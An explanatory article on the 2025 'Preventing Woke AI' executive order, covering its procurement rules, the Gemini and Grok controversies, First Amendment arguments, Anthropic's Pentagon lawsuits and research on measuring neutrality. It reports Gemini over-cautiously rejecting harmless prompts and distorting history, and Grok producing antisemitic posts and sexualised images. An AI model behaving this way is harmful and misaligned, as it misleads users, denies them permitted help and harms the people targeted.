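# Reactions to Trump's "Preventing Woke AI" executive order from civil society, industry and scholars

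## What the order requires, and the Gemini and Grok controversies around it

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two tests, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. "Woke" began as slang for alertness to racial injustice, and American conservatives now use it as a term of abuse for progressive ideas about race and gender. The order covers only federal purchasing, but the Associated Press, in *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), published in The Star, called it Washington's first open attempt to influence the ideology of AI systems. Civil rights groups, technology companies, legal scholars and think tanks on the left and right have argued about it since.

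A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that answers prompts in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all run on LLMs. The model learns to predict text by training on a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet, and picks up the slants of that writing. Developers then tune it, for instance by paying people to rate its answers and adjusting it towards the ones the raters prefer. The developer or a business that deploys the model can also shape its answers with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything.

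A political slant can enter at any of these stages. In a Washington Post article republished by Jewish World Review, experts explained that a chatbot may repeat misogynist tropes from an anonymous forum in reply to one prompt and corporate diversity policy in reply to the next. Fabio Motoki, who studies political bias in chatbots, told the Post that training such biases out is notoriously tricky. A reader who sees only a slanted answer usually cannot tell whether somebody chose the slant, caused it by accident or failed to remove it, and much of the argument over the order concerns this difficulty.

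### The text of the order

The official text, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), in the Federal Register, opens with a statement of purpose in which Trump singles out one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as "an existential threat to reliable AI". DEI usually means the programmes through which employers, universities and agencies try to recruit people from under-represented groups and treat them fairly. Here the term covers a good deal more:

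- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how the races and sexes appear in a model's outputs
- incorporating "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism"
- discriminating by race or sex

Of these items, a false statement about history is an error whatever the reader's politics, but the "incorporation" of a concept is much vaguer. The phrase could cover a model that accurately explains what scholars mean by systemic racism as well as one that assumes they are right. The list is in the preamble, not among the formal definitions, although DEI appears again in the operative rule as the only example of an ideological dogma.

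Section 3 of the order allows agency heads to buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

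Under the exception, a user who asks for a speech in favour of affirmative action can have one, and a developer that is open about its judgments can at least argue that it complies. Section 4 strengthens that argument, because vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. On this reading, the neutrality principle is largely a disclosure rule. But the sentence about dogmas has no such exception, and a strict official could apply it to a model whose developer had disclosed everything. The order also treats intent inconsistently, since the ban on encoding judgments covers only intentional acts, while a model can fail the truth-seeking test without anyone intending it.

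Trump left the details to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had 120 days to write guidance for agencies. The guidance had to allow for technical limitations, give vendors latitude in how they comply, and make "exceptions as appropriate" for national security systems. OMB issued it on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. From then on, agencies had to write the two principles into every new LLM contract and, where practicable, into existing ones. They had a further 90 days to adopt procedures for checking compliance. If a vendor breaches the terms and does not fix the breach within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for taking the model out of service. That charge has no cap, so a vendor that sells to the government for a nominal fee, as several did in 2025, could owe far more than it earned from the sale.

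### Gemini, February 2024

To justify the order, Trump cited three failures without naming a product. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its images. Another would not make images celebrating white people's achievements, though it did so for other races. In a third case, a model answered that a user should not "misgender" someone (refer to them by the wrong gender) even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

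Press coverage points to one product, Google's Gemini, as the source of the order's examples, although the wording suggests several. Gizmodo's *Can 'MechaHitler' Pass Trump's Anti-Woke AI Test?* linked the historical images to Gemini. Slightly more tentatively, it traced the apocalypse answer to a question that conservatives had asked the chatbot about Caitlyn Jenner, the transgender former Olympic athlete. The best match for the refusal to celebrate white people is a 2024 headline in Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, which reported that Google had apologised for that behaviour. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a fact sheet from the day of signing, repeated only the other two examples.

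Google launched image generation in the Gemini app at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks users were circulating pictures of Black and Asian men as American founders, ethnically diverse Vikings, and German soldiers of the Second World War as people of colour. Google stopped the tool from generating images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of earlier image generators and to work for users around the world, since someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, may well want to see a range of people. By his account, the tuning made no allowance for requests "that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model became far more cautious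 than Google intended and rejected harmless prompts as sensitive.

Raghavan promised extensive testing before Google switched the feature back on. In a note to staff that Michigan Public (2024) published in an NPR report, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable." He announced structural changes, new product guidelines, a stricter launch process, and more evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

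This partly supports Trump's claim that the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy." Google chose to vary the people in its images, and that choice overrode historical fact in a product already in public use. The company had an obvious interest in calling the inaccuracies a mistake, but the pictures support that explanation. An instruction to vary people's appearance, with no exceptions for history, would produce a racially mixed German army of the 1940s, which nobody pursuing diversity as a political cause would want. Google also had a reason for the tuning that the order does not mention, since image generators, as Gizmodo pointed out, can depict leaders as men and prisoners as Black.

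The best-known example of the problem comes from a kind of model that the order does not automatically cover. Google built the feature on Imagen 2, which generates images, while the order defines an LLM as a model that generates natural-language responses. OMB was to advise agencies on whether to extend the principles to other kinds of models. The apocalypse answer fits the order's definition better because it was text.

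### The case for the order, and doubts on the right

Republican complaints about biased AI date back at least to the Gemini pictures, according to The New York Times' *The chat-bot culture wars are here*. Trump presented the order as an answer to those complaints. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said at the signing event, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). He added that the government would from then on deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality".

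Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist known for campaigns against critical race theory and DEI, made a fuller argument in City Journal. Some weeks before the signing, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI adviser, had asked Rufo how to define "woke AI" and what principles would keep the government from buying it. Rufo started from the premise that developers cannot avoid choosing values. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on a published "constitution" that draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and, in Rufo's telling, on critical race theory. Rufo argued that the government may decline to buy models whose ideology it rejects, though companies may pick any ideology they like.

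This is a good argument about what the government should buy. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarise records or answer the public has every reason to refuse one that distorts facts, and Gemini had shown that a developer's tuning can distort them. But if every model reflects somebody's values, agencies cannot buy a neutral one, and the AI "aligned with America's national interests" that Rufo ended by asking for is also a choice of values. Rufo also expected the government's purchasing power to steer the whole industry. That aim goes well beyond a buyer choosing for itself, and it is one source of the constitutional objections to the order.

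Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, gave a more modest account of the order. The White House released the plan, a policy blueprint, on the same day as the order, and Ball left government soon afterwards. In an interview for the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), Alan Rozenshtein thought the order's fiery preamble and restrained rules read like the work of two authors. Ball agreed only in part. He said the drafters had confined the policy to what they were confident they had the power to do. They wanted developers to be open about how they handle questions of value, and were not trying to police what an AI company says to a private citizen or to settle what is true. Ball himself worried that someone might program a future model to undermine a sitting president too subtly for anyone to notice. The government has a clear interest in knowing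 about that, at least in the models it buys.

Ball's account fits the order's disclosure provisions well but fits its preamble poorly. His worry is less partisan than the preamble, because it would also apply to a model that secretly favoured a president.

Some on the right had doubts about the order. R Street, a free-market think tank that praised the Action Plan as a whole, warned that the order risked government overreach. Its analysts called neutrality a worthy aspiration but wrote that it does not translate into rules officials can easily enforce, and that each new administration could redefine bias to suit itself. They also thought the order contradicted the administration's position that government should stay out of private platforms' speech decisions. R Street quoted Greg Lukianoff, president of the free-speech group FIRE, who said that letting the government decide what such principles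 mean in practice "is where things always get hairy". R Street did not think the order was likely to conflict with the First Amendment, but it would have preferred the administration to target state laws such as Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which bind private developers directly. A sympathetic commentary, RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025), called for agencies to adopt shared tests and not "dictate acceptable worldviews".

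Scholars who spoke to NPR questioned the order's factual premise. NPR reported that some studies had found chatbots giving left-of-centre answers on policy questions, but that there was no proof that any major developer had designed a chatbot to give liberal answers and censor conservative ones. The Gemini episode is evidence that Google deliberately tuned its model for demographic variety, but that is narrower than a political programme, so it does not quite contradict the scholars.

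### Grok and the federal contracts

Critics had a counter-example in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In early July 2025, about two weeks before Trump signed the order, Grok produced a run of antisemitic posts on the social network X. The Daily Beast reproduced several, including one that linked "anti-white hate" to people with Ashkenazi Jewish surnames and another that named Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with such hatred. Grok also began calling itself "MechaHitler".

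xAI blamed outdated code, according to NPR, and in particular an instruction to be "maximally based", slang for holding strong opinions even if they are troubling. A similar line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The company said it had fixed the problem. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, saw a predictable result of poor control over data quality and disabled safeguards in a product that Musk had conceived as a sort of "anti-woke AI".

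As with Gemini, a company gave its product a vague instruction and then disowned the results. If anything, xAI's wording comes closer to what the order forbids, because it explicitly targeted political correctness. Grok's posts also plainly failed the order's truth-seeking principle, even if, as a defender could argue, an instruction to be blunt is a matter of tone and encodes no judgment on any issue.

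Within days of the posts, the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, had apparently been preparing a deal with xAI that fell through after the posts, FedScoop wrote, citing Wired. The White House then intervened. Landymore, also drawing on Wired, quoted an email in which the GSA official Josh Gruenbaum told staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". The schedule is GSA's list of approved products.

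The agreement followed on 25 September 2025. According to GSA (2025), it gave every federal agency access to Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 per agency. The offer runs for 18 months, to March 2027, which was the longest term of any such AI deal at the time. xAI also promised engineers and training. Gruenbaum spoke of accountable government and the global AI race, and Musk thanked Trump, but neither mentioned the order.

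Opponents of the order raised the issue of Grok on the day it was signed. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, proposed asking whether the government would ban Grok, as Bellan reported in *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order could reshape how US tech companies train their models* (2025). Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, calling the policy "factually baseless and patently unconstitutional" and urging the companies to fight it (Markey, 2025). His main evidence was a post of 1 May 2025 in which Grok stated that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right". Markey wrote that congressional Republicans would have opened an investigation if ChatGPT or Gemini had said the same about appealing to the left. The double standard may well be real, but a chatbot's remarks about its own training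 are generated text like any other, and they are poor evidence of what its developer did. xAI's own account of its instructions is much better evidence.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, tried to use the order against Grok. On 28 August 2025, it and more than 30 other organisations asked OMB to bar Grok from federal work. Axios (2025) noted that most of these groups oppose much of Trump's agenda. In their letter (Public Citizen, 2025), they cited Grok's talk of a "white genocide" in South Africa, scepticism about the Holocaust death toll, climate denial and July posts, and argued that this record failed both of the order's principles. They also opposed federal use of any LLM until Congress passes strong regulation. J.B. Branch, who led the campaign, told FedScoop that the government's interest in Grok "smacks of hypocrisy".

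The closest thing to an official reply came at a Senate hearing on 10 September. Jacky Rosen, a Democrat from Nevada, confronted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, with examples of Grok's antisemitism. Kratsios answered that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate" and were the sort of behaviour the order was meant to prevent. Markey then asked about Grok's supposed conservative training, and Kratsios said only that a model would violate the order "if" it was not truth-seeking or accurate. A second letter, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), overstated this testimony by treating it as an admission that Grok violated the order. Kratsios conceded that particular outputs were bad but made no finding about the product.

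A third letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), is dated 2 February. By then, Grok had also produced sexualised images of women without their consent and of minors, and GSA was still offering it to agencies. Those images are a grave safety failure, but they have little to do with truth-seeking or neutrality. The coalition's better argument here relied on a separate OMB memorandum of April 2025, which requires agencies to stop using AI systems whose risks they cannot adequately reduce. The coalition also asked OMB to say publicly whether anyone had evaluated Grok under the order.

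Whether this amounts to uneven enforcement depends partly on dates. xAI's Pentagon contract came before the order, and some military uses may fall under the order's national security exception. GSA signed its agreement with xAI eleven weeks before OMB issued the guidance, so the agreement did not yet have to include the order's principles. In February 2026, agencies still had until 11 March to adopt their compliance procedures. In 2025 the government also bought from companies that the order's supporters had complained about. Google, whose product had supplied Trump's examples, won a Pentagon contract of the same size as xAI's. So did Anthropic, whose AI, according to Rufo, was widely considered the most left-wing, and Anthropic had a GSA deal before xAI did. But the email that Wired obtained shows that the White House pressed for xAI in particular, whose Grok chatbot had recently praised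 Hitler, only weeks after Trump signed the order.

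## Whether the order violates the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are strictest about viewpoint discrimination, which is burdening speech because of the opinion it expresses. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law against selling chatbots that endorse DEI. The order instead sets terms for federal purchases, where the government has much more freedom. Some opponents called it unconstitutional within days, but the more careful of them accept that the government may be selective about its own tools. Their case depends on how the order affects the tools everyone else uses.

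### What the government may buy

Under the government speech doctrine, the government may take sides when it speaks for itself. A health department, for example, can campaign against smoking without presenting the tobacco companies' side. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, applied the doctrine to the order in a podcast, *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025). He argued that the government may also take sides when it buys things for its own use, so an agency can pick whichever model it thinks most useful, whatever the model's slant.

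His main precedent was *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). Federal rules barred family-planning clinics from counselling patients about abortion within projects that received federal grants. The Supreme Court upheld the rules 5–4. The clinics could still discuss abortion in a separate programme that did not use the grant money.

*NEA v. Finley* (1998) also helps the government. Congress had told the National Endowment for the Arts to consider general standards of decency and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when judging grant applications. The Court upheld that instruction by eight votes to one, partly because these standards were only one consideration among several. But the justices warned that they would see the matter differently if the agency used such subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured viewpoints. The order is stricter than Congress's instruction because it bars agencies from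 buying a model that fails its principles.

The government loses much of this freedom when it pays to support other people's messages. FIRE, writing about Trump's other funding restrictions before this order, cited the University of Virginia, which violated the First Amendment by refusing to fund a student magazine because of its religious viewpoint. The fund existed to help students express their own views. An agency that buys a chatbot to draft its letters is paying for help with its own message, so *Rust* seems the better fit.

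The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the order "heavy-handed censorship" but conceded that the First Amendment lets the government choose to buy only services that reflect its own views. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a technology policy nonprofit, conceded slightly less. He told Oremus (2025), in *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*, that the administration has some latitude to set standards for what it buys, provided that any limits on speech relate to the purposes for which it uses the product. For example, an agency that uses a model to answer questions about crop insurance has an obvious reason to insist on accurate answers on that subject, but a weaker reason to care how the model discusses transgender care.

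### Conditions that reach outside the contract

An unconstitutional condition requires someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a government benefit. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, CDT noted that the Supreme Court has barred the government from using its spending power to control contractors' speech outside the scope of the contract. This description best fits *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013).

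Congress had funded private groups to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, on two conditions. The groups could not spend the money on promoting the legalisation of prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. They challenged only the second condition, fearing that the policy would alienate some governments, make it harder to work with prostitutes, and govern what they said at privately funded events.

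The Court ruled six to two for the groups. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished between conditions that define what a programme pays for and conditions that use the funding to regulate speech outside the programme. An organisation cannot hold a belief only while it is spending federal money, so the required policy also affected the rest of its work. Roberts admitted that the line is not always clear, because the government could define almost any programme broadly enough to include the condition it wants.

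On its face, the order is closer to *Rust*, because it governs only the models that agencies buy. Rozenshtein said there had been a fear before the signing that Trump would judge companies by every model they made, including those for the public. He said the final text lets a company sell "WokeGPT" to anyone it likes and a different model to the government.

Civil liberties groups doubted that the effects would be limited to federal contracts. EFF argued that the government may not use its purchasing power to influence what information is available to the public, and that features built to win lucrative federal contracts often reach ordinary users. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was more tentative. Its July 2025 statement, by senior policy counsel Cody Venzke, was mainly about the AI Action Plan and criticized the plan's treatment of state AI laws at greatest length. One sentence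 addressed the plan's call for contractors to supply only systems free from "top-down ideological bias", warning that such provisions "may have downstream impacts on free speech" and could limit what AI systems tell people about subjects such as race and climate. Venzke did not argue that the order itself was unconstitutional.

### Whose speech a model's answers are

These arguments assume that a chatbot's answers are speech and that somebody with constitutional rights is speaking. The model has no such rights. The developer may have a claim, because it decides how the model should handle contested questions and trains it accordingly. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as the platform's expression when those choices follow its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same applies to algorithms that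 simply give users what their past behaviour suggests they want. Tuning a model to a published set of values looks more like applying content standards, but courts have not settled the point. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Users may also have a claim, because the First Amendment protects the right to receive information.

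The order's focus on intent complicates its defence against a First Amendment challenge. Its ban on encoding judgments restricts those a developer deliberately builds into a model, but not a slant the model picks up from its training text. The deliberate judgments have a much better claim to be the developer's speech, because a slant picked up in training expresses nobody's opinion in particular.

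The government can choose its own words no matter who drafts them, so the First Amendment question matters little for the copy of a model that an agency buys, but it does matter for the copies everyone else uses.

### A new prompt or a retrained model

Suppose a company offers a model to the public through an app and wants to sell it to a federal agency. It writes a separate system prompt for the agency's version, telling the model to set out the evidence on contested questions and volunteer no political judgments. It shows the agency the prompt and leaves the public app unchanged. The constitutional objection is weak here because the arrangement closely resembles *Rust*, with the company following the government's terms in the government's version and saying what it likes elsewhere. Rozenshtein expected companies to comply in roughly this way, because they can give different customers different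 prompts at fairly low cost.

Suppose an official finds that the answers still show an ideological slant and blames the training. A new prompt might not be enough, because the order allows agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" its principles, and a company does most of its development before it writes a prompt for any particular customer. The company could build a second model for the government. In Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025), former Biden official Venkatasubramanian predicted "different classes of models", one for agencies and one for the public. But training and maintaining two models costs more than one, so the company might instead rewrite the guidelines for the people who rate its model's answers, retrain the model and sell it to everyone.

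A federal contract would then change the answers the public gets. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) gave a similar example, in which a college student researching climate change gets much the same answers as an Environmental Protection Agency official evaluating grant applications. This case is harder for the government because the condition reaches beyond what the agency pays for. A company can't confine a judgment trained into a shared model to its federal business, just as the AIDS groups couldn't confine their opposition to prostitution to their federally funded work.

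The government would still have good replies. The order does not tell anyone to retrain a public model, and the company could have disclosed its methods instead. Federal purchasing standards often change what manufacturers sell to everyone, and a plaintiff would have to show that the contract terms, rather than the company's own commercial judgment, caused the change. Rozenshtein accepted that huge spillovers onto general users would support a First Amendment argument based on effects. He thought them unlikely because developers have limited control over what a model absorbs from something like the entire internet. His point is fair for the first stage of training but weaker for later tuning, where developers have much more control. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher on the same podcast, said the First Amendment concerns she had seen raised were about tuning.

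Evidence of purpose could also count against the government. Rufo, who helped shape the order, wrote in City Journal that it creates "powerful incentives for developers". At the signing, Axios reported, Trump encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". The order's preamble opens with how "Americans of all ages" learn and consume information, which has little to do with office software for civil servants. The government's lawyers could respond by citing the preamble's statement that the federal government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private marketplace.

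### Vague terms and the disclosure defence

CDT called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends. Jain added that the order is not neutral, because it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints and no right-leaning ones. The order's examples fit that description, and Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one". But the operative rule covers partisan or ideological judgments of any kind, and Kratsios told senators that it was meant to prevent things like Grok's antisemitic posts. Jain's point therefore seems more useful as evidence of motive than as a reading of the rule. It would be much stronger if agencies enforced the order against only one side.

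Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, went further in Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025), calling the policy top-down censorship and a violation of the First Amendment. He cited Justice Antonin Scalia's warning in a 2015 case that vague laws invite arbitrary power. To show what an official might count as bias, he pointed to Missouri's attorney general, who had written to four technology companies because their chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The Brennan Center feared that agency heads could use the order's vague wording to make companies suppress reporting on intelligence leaks or conflicts of interest.

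Vagueness is probably weaker as a legal argument than as a political one. Scalia was writing about a criminal sentencing law, and in *Finley* the Court reasoned that imprecise criteria do less constitutional harm when the government hands out money than when it punishes people. A company that fails to win a contract would have trouble overcoming that reasoning, but one that loses an existing contract and is charged for removing its model would have a better complaint, although it would have signed the terms.

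The Brennan Center was more specific than Wheeler about when the order could violate the First Amendment. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot's answer offends the administration and goes viral, and officials then threaten the developer's contracts to force drastic changes. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a nonpartisan think tank, viewed the order more favorably but had a similar concern. Arnold told Oremus that the text was "pretty reasonable", and that the result would be acceptable if officials focused on disclosure but would set a bad precedent if they turned to ideological pressure.

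The best defence of the order rests on disclosure. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press, in an article carried by The Star, that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda". He reads it as requiring companies only to disclose any deliberate methods of guiding a model, which is a reasonable account of the clause on intentional encoding. He goes too far in saying that nothing in the order requires or forbids particular types of output, because the truth-seeking principle and the ban on favouring "ideological dogmas" both govern output.

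A duty to disclose can itself raise a First Amendment problem because it compels speech, but Rozenshtein thought this one would survive a challenge. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information, such as food ingredients, when it has a reasonable interest in doing so. He thought the text of a system prompt was this kind of information, and added that any buyer may reasonably ask what it is buying.

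The AIDS groups won even though they could have turned down federal money, which weakens another possible defense of the order, that no company has to sell to the government. Jim Secreto, a former Biden official, told the Associated Press that contracts worth this much create "strong pressure for companies to self-censor". Even so, Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the order is "likely constitutional", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025). That seems right for the text as written, if agencies accept disclosure and judge only the version they buy.

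### Lawsuits over the order and over contractors' speech

Nobody appears to have sued over the order itself by late 2026. Rozenshtein had predicted this, reasoning that a large AI company would have little desire to sue a potential customer. The Brennan Center had suggested that the risk of long litigation and the administration's record of retaliation might frighten companies into complying. An ordinary user could try to sue, but would have to trace a changed answer to a federal contract.

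Courts have heard challenges to other Trump orders on DEI, with mixed results. Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declined to block three such orders in a case brought by the National Urban League and other groups (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). A Maryland court blocked some of the 2025 orders, but an appeals court suspended that decision, ESG Dive reported. Another suit, described by the legal group Democracy Forward, concerns a March 2026 order that restricts contractors' DEI activities. The plaintiffs allege viewpoint discrimination and vagueness, so a ruling could be relevant to the AI order, though the March order covers contractors' own activities, not their AI models' output.

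The most relevant rulings come from Anthropic's lawsuit over its blacklisting by the Pentagon, although that case concerned a different government action and neither truth-seeking nor neutrality was at issue. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in late February and early March 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it.

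The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the First Amendment protects existing contractors against retaliation for their speech, but it did not decide whether companies bidding for new work are protected too. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found such retaliation against Anthropic. In an early ruling that paused Trump's ban on the company's AI tool, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she said that the Defense Department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command, and that the measures looked designed to punish. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety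 refusals*. The department may still choose another vendor by lawful means, MeriTalk reported. Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech, as EFF's Guariglia (2026) noted in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different statute. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduced the court's First Amendment reasoning. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took materially adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had proved the first two elements but not the third. The company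 had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department gave it a contract and sought to expand the relationship, and the department acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Despite Hegseth's complaints about "sanctimonious rhetoric", the majority found that "the nub of this dispute was contractual". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute did not authorise the action, and she did not address the First Amendment.

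Both courts treated the company's advocacy as protected, and neither thought the government had to keep buying from it. A vendor that lost a sale because it refused to sign the order's principles would have a weak retaliation claim, at least under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. That court's ruling does not settle whether the principles are lawful terms, because the Pentagon's term governed what the buyer could do with the model, while the order's principles govern what the model tells people. If officials went beyond cancelling a contract and tried to punish a company for its public chatbot's answers, Lin's ruling would be the closer precedent.

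Neither decision is necessarily final. The government was expected to fight Lin's ruling, according to the Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had overlooked evidence of motive in the department's own words and in Lin's findings. The request still appeared to be pending on 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

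## Whether a language model's neutrality can be defined and tested

An agency that wants to do more than read a vendor's disclosures has to decide what counts as a neutral answer and how to recognise one. The order gives little guidance because it sets no test or passing score.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

People who call a chatbot neutral may mean any of four things:

- It treats opposed requests equally, so a conservative who wants help with a speech gets as good a draft as a progressive does.
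- Its positions lie near the midpoint of public opinion.
- It declines to take sides.
- It follows the evidence, whichever party that helps.

These meanings of neutrality can require different answers to contested questions of fact. Suppose a user asks whether human activity has caused most of the global warming since 1950, and the model says yes and adds that the evidence is very strong. The answer is faithful to the evidence, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree. But it takes a side in a political dispute, and it differs from the midpoint of American opinion, because the public is less sure than the scientists. If the model had replied only that people disagree, it would have avoided taking sides and been closer to the midpoint, but it would have misled the user about the science. To test whether the model treats both sides equally, a tester would have to ask it for the best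 case on each side and compare the two.

The order's truth-seeking principle clearly favours the first answer. The neutrality principle need not conflict with truth-seeking, since a model that reports strong evidence is not manipulating its response to serve a dogma. The two conflict when an official judges neutrality by how often a model's answers agree with each party. If the evidence supports one party's claim, an accurate model will look partisan, and its developer can improve the score only by making the model vaguer or wrong.

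*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Suyash Fulay and others in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. This suggests that a developer honestly trying to meet the order's truth-seeking principle could drift away from its neutrality principle. It does not prove that left-wing views are truer, because the training may have taught the models more than facts.

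Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, told The Washington Post that answering political questions usually means combining the facts with one's own values. For example, climate science alone can't settle whether to tax carbon.

### Approximations of neutrality

Some scholars think full neutrality is impossible. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, published a few months before the order, that the political spectrum has no neutral point because moderate views are also political positions. They also argue that staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, and that even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility. They add that models learn from biased text and biased raters, and that because answers vary at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply.

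These arguments seem right about absolute neutrality, but they do not make every standard useless. Fisher and colleagues themselves recommend approximations and describe the drawbacks of each. A model can refuse political questions, which is fair but unhelpful. It can present every reasonable viewpoint, which informs the user but makes answers long and requires someone to decide which viewpoints are reasonable. Or it can give a slanted answer and label it as such, which leaves the user in control but does not remove the slant.

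*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise definition, and cites the order as one reason the question matters. It defines a neutral answer by how people on each side of an issue rate it. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method first discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. Among the rest, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Without the first step, the method could choose an answer that both sides dislike equally, which would be balanced but of little use.

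The researchers tested the definition on 20 divisive American issues, with 7,434 participants and prompts adapted from Reddit posts. They compared five models' default answers with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 when it was instructed to write one paragraph for each side. These two-sided answers averaged 0.68 among participants on the conservative side and 0.69 among those on the liberal side, and came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues. GPT's default answers scored 0.60 with the conservative side and 0.72 with the liberal side. Grok's scores were nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.61, but on almost every issue some other answer scored higher with one side without scoring lower with the other.

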